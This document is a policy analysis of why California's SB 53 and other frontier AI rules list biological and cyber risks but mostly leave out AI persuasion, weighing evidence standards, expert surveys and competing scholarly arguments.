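Newsom asked three scholars to lead an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out in June 2025. It sorted AI risks into two groups, following the first *International AI Safety Report*. The group with clear evidence of harm contained scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The group with "unclear but growing evidence" contained hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs. The report mentioned manipulation of public opinion as a possible misuse but put it in neither group.

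Three months later, SB 53 became law. Its list of catastrophic risks came almost entirely from the second group, which the governor's own experts considered less well established. Lawmakers had some reason to leave out the first group, since California already had laws against fraud, child abuse material and many privacy violations.

Evidence still mattered, but mostly evidence of what models could do. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy need not wait for observed harm, because people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They say the evidence that AI could help novices with weapons had grown even in the three months since their draft. They cite, among other things, o3's score against expert virologists, Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, and an OpenAI statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create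 known biological threats.

By this standard, there was a good case for putting persuasion on the list too. A preprint of the largest study had been public since July 2025, two months before the law passed, though the journal version did not appear until December. Smaller experiments had also shown that AI-written propaganda could change people's reported views.

Doubts about the evidence seem to have affected what SB 53 requires of developers more than which risks it names. The law mainly requires them to publish their plans and report incidents, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

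The cyber clause is the clearest sign that observed harm did not decide what the law covers, because the clause leaves out attacks that people direct. A month after the law took effect, the new *International AI Safety Report* found that AI was not yet carrying out attacks fully autonomously, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

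### What else could explain the list

The size of the worst case has the most direct support as an explanation, because California's law and OpenAI's framework both cover only harm above a certain size. A pandemic could easily exceed both thresholds. A cyberattack could exceed California's, while an influence campaign would rarely cause deaths or property damage directly. But size can't explain why the EU code and Google DeepMind include manipulation, unless they count other kinds of harm.

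California also requires the harm to come from a single incident. Ten thousand separate scams that each took $200,000 would cost their victims $2 billion, but none would reach the threshold. This requirement makes it hard for persuasion to qualify, because a campaign has small effects on many people. It does not explain why biology gets stricter treatment than cyber, since investigators can usually trace a break-in more easily than an outbreak, which might have natural causes.

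Existing law made biology an easy choice. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. A legislature that adds duties for AI developers doesn't have to decide whether making such a weapon is wrong. Hacking is also a crime, but most political persuasion is legal. Existing law can also be an argument against new rules. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

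Free-speech law is the best explanation for why the EU code names political persuasion as a model risk and none of the three American government rules does. American courts have shown how hard the subject is to regulate. A federal judge, for example, struck down California's two laws on election deepfakes. However, SB 53 mostly requires testing and disclosure, and requiring companies to measure how persuasive a model is would restrict speech much less than banning deceptive videos. Free-speech law also can't explain OpenAI's choice, because the First Amendment limits governments, not companies. Showing that free-speech concerns shaped SB 53 would require drafts or testimony in which lawmakers considered covering persuasion and dropped it for that reason.

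Lobbying may have influenced the details of the rules. AI companies would benefit from a high damage threshold or a narrow cyber clause, and they might prefer rules on rare catastrophes to rules on everyday fraud, because fraud rules would affect far more of their products. But having a motive is weak evidence that they influenced the bills, and comparing successive drafts with what the companies asked for at each stage would provide better evidence.

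These explanations can all be partly right. The severity of the worst case probably explains most of why the rules put biology first, and free speech probably explains much of why American law doesn't cover persuasion. Neither reason has much to do with how strong the evidence is.

### Whether experts rank risks the same way

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, is a partial check. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 AI risks between September and November 2025.

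The study put biological weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so it can't show which worried experts more. The combined category was among the top five for severity. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% interval 15 to 27.5%). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

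The overall ranking follows severity more than the strength of the evidence. Fraud is among the best-documented AI harms, but it was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common concerns. Concentration of power was on both lists, although its worst effects are still predictions. This is partly because the study included an explicit question about how bad each risk could become.

These experts gave persuasion much more weight than American law does. When each could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, 73 (26.8%) chose weapons and cyberattacks and 60 (22.1%) chose disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study's severity scale may explain some of the difference from the law, because it counts damage to democracy as well as deaths and money. Its top level includes both a global collapse of democracy and more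 than a million deaths. California's definition of a catastrophe doesn't include damage to democracy.

The probabilities warrant caution because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Only respondents with relevant expertise estimated the severity of each risk, and past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

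Experts could also give the same rating for different reasons. One participant pointed out that cyberattacks already cause more economic damage in a year than the study's threshold for a catastrophe, while another might have been thinking of a future pandemic. Because the study combined these risks into one category, the ratings don't show whether an expert was relying on observed harm or a possible worst case.

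### When concern comes before the evidence

Official attention can also lead to evidence. Peppin and colleagues describe how media reports about AI and biology, often featuring company executives and heads of think tanks, led policymakers to take an interest. The British and American AI institutes and some developers then tested models for biological risks.

Company frameworks had a similar effect. Anthropic ran its planning trial because it needed to know whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's weapons threshold. California's expert report then cited Anthropic's decision as a sign that the risk was growing. A risk already on a company's list is therefore more likely to produce results that later justify putting it in a law.

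The amount of evidence about a risk therefore partly reflects how worried people were before they had it. The results can still be right, and testing can reassure people as well as alarm them. The trial with 153 novices led more forecasters to lower their estimates of a major outbreak than to raise them. Governments may also have helped biology trials raise money by treating the subject as important, but establishing that would require the funders' own account of why they paid.

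The same process could now produce more evidence on persuasion. Companies that signed the EU code have to assess harmful manipulation, so they will probably test for it more often. If they publish the results, a future legislature will have more evidence than California's had in 2025.

### How much proof a rule needs

Peppin and colleagues are the most direct critics of the focus on biology. In a June 2025 review, they found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. In the most alarming one, groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots for this purpose. The study concluded that AI would make pandemic-causing agents "widely accessible", but it had no comparison group using only the internet. None of the other three clearly found a statistically significant effect.

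The studies were also not very independent of each other. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later graded the plans in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4. If its specialists consistently overlook something, several of the best-known results could have the same flaw.

In their review, Peppin and colleagues cite the lack of significant results, but also point out that planning is only an early stage of an attack and that a person would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skills. They doubt that specialist biological models are an immediate danger, since useful data are scarce and the models can fail at tasks they are meant to do well. They call biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but say it would be irresponsible to dismiss it.

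Later evidence only partly supports the review's arguments. The novice trial found no large benefit in the laboratory, but it could not rule out a smaller one, and newer models give better advice. The review's conclusion was a fair reading of the research in early 2025, but applying it unchanged to the models of December 2026 would be a mistake. The review's best remaining argument is that governments have limited money and staff, and a test that measures only what a chatbot knows can use up both without showing whether an attack has become more likely.

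Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof favours whatever is easy to measure and has already happened. They give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. If every launch had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. The engineers were more reassured by the clean record than they should have been, and governments could make the same mistake about the absence of AI-assisted biological attacks.

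Their solution treats two kinds of rule differently. "Substantive" rules limit what a developer may do with a model, for example by forbidding its release, while "process" rules govern how the developer works, for example by requiring it to assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less. Their 15 proposed measures apply to any risk, so a legislature could adopt them without first deciding whether to list persuasion alongside biological weapons.

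Casper and colleagues mainly criticize 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, who published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in 2024. According to Stanford RegLab, the statement warns that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks. Casper and colleagues call its proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and object that it did not disclose five authors' ties to AI companies. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

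California's expert report, which Bommasani helped to write, states the position better. It accepts simulations, historical comparisons and tests of models as evidence, so lawmakers would not have to wait until people are harmed. It also says they should consider marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond older technologies such as search engines. Considering marginal risk is the best answer to people who rely on the worst case alone. A pandemic would be terrible with or without AI, so its severity can't show that a rule about AI would prevent one.

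By mid-2025, the two sides had moved close together. Both wanted more disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. Casper and Bommasani even co-wrote the review with Peppin and colleagues. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when a government may restrict a model before anyone has shown that it causes harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if AI suddenly improves. The 2026 edition kept the term, according to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*. The dilemma does not settle which mistake a government should prefer, and the answer may differ across the three risks.

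Waiting a few months usually brings new data on cyber risks, and most attacks do limited damage. Waiting for evidence from a biological attack could mean accepting a disaster, but a government could instead wait a year or two for a larger laboratory trial. For persuasion, waiting may not help unless researchers get access to the data they need.

Some supporters of evidence-based policy suggest agreeing in advance which findings should trigger which measures, as governments sometimes do in economic policy. People who disagree about whether a danger is real can still agree on what to do if a test finds it. But the agreement must also cover unclear results, which are common in biology. Anthropic's policy covered them in May 2025 by calling for stronger safeguards when the company could not tell whether they were necessary. A law could use the same default or the opposite one, and for biology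 that choice might matter more than the threshold.
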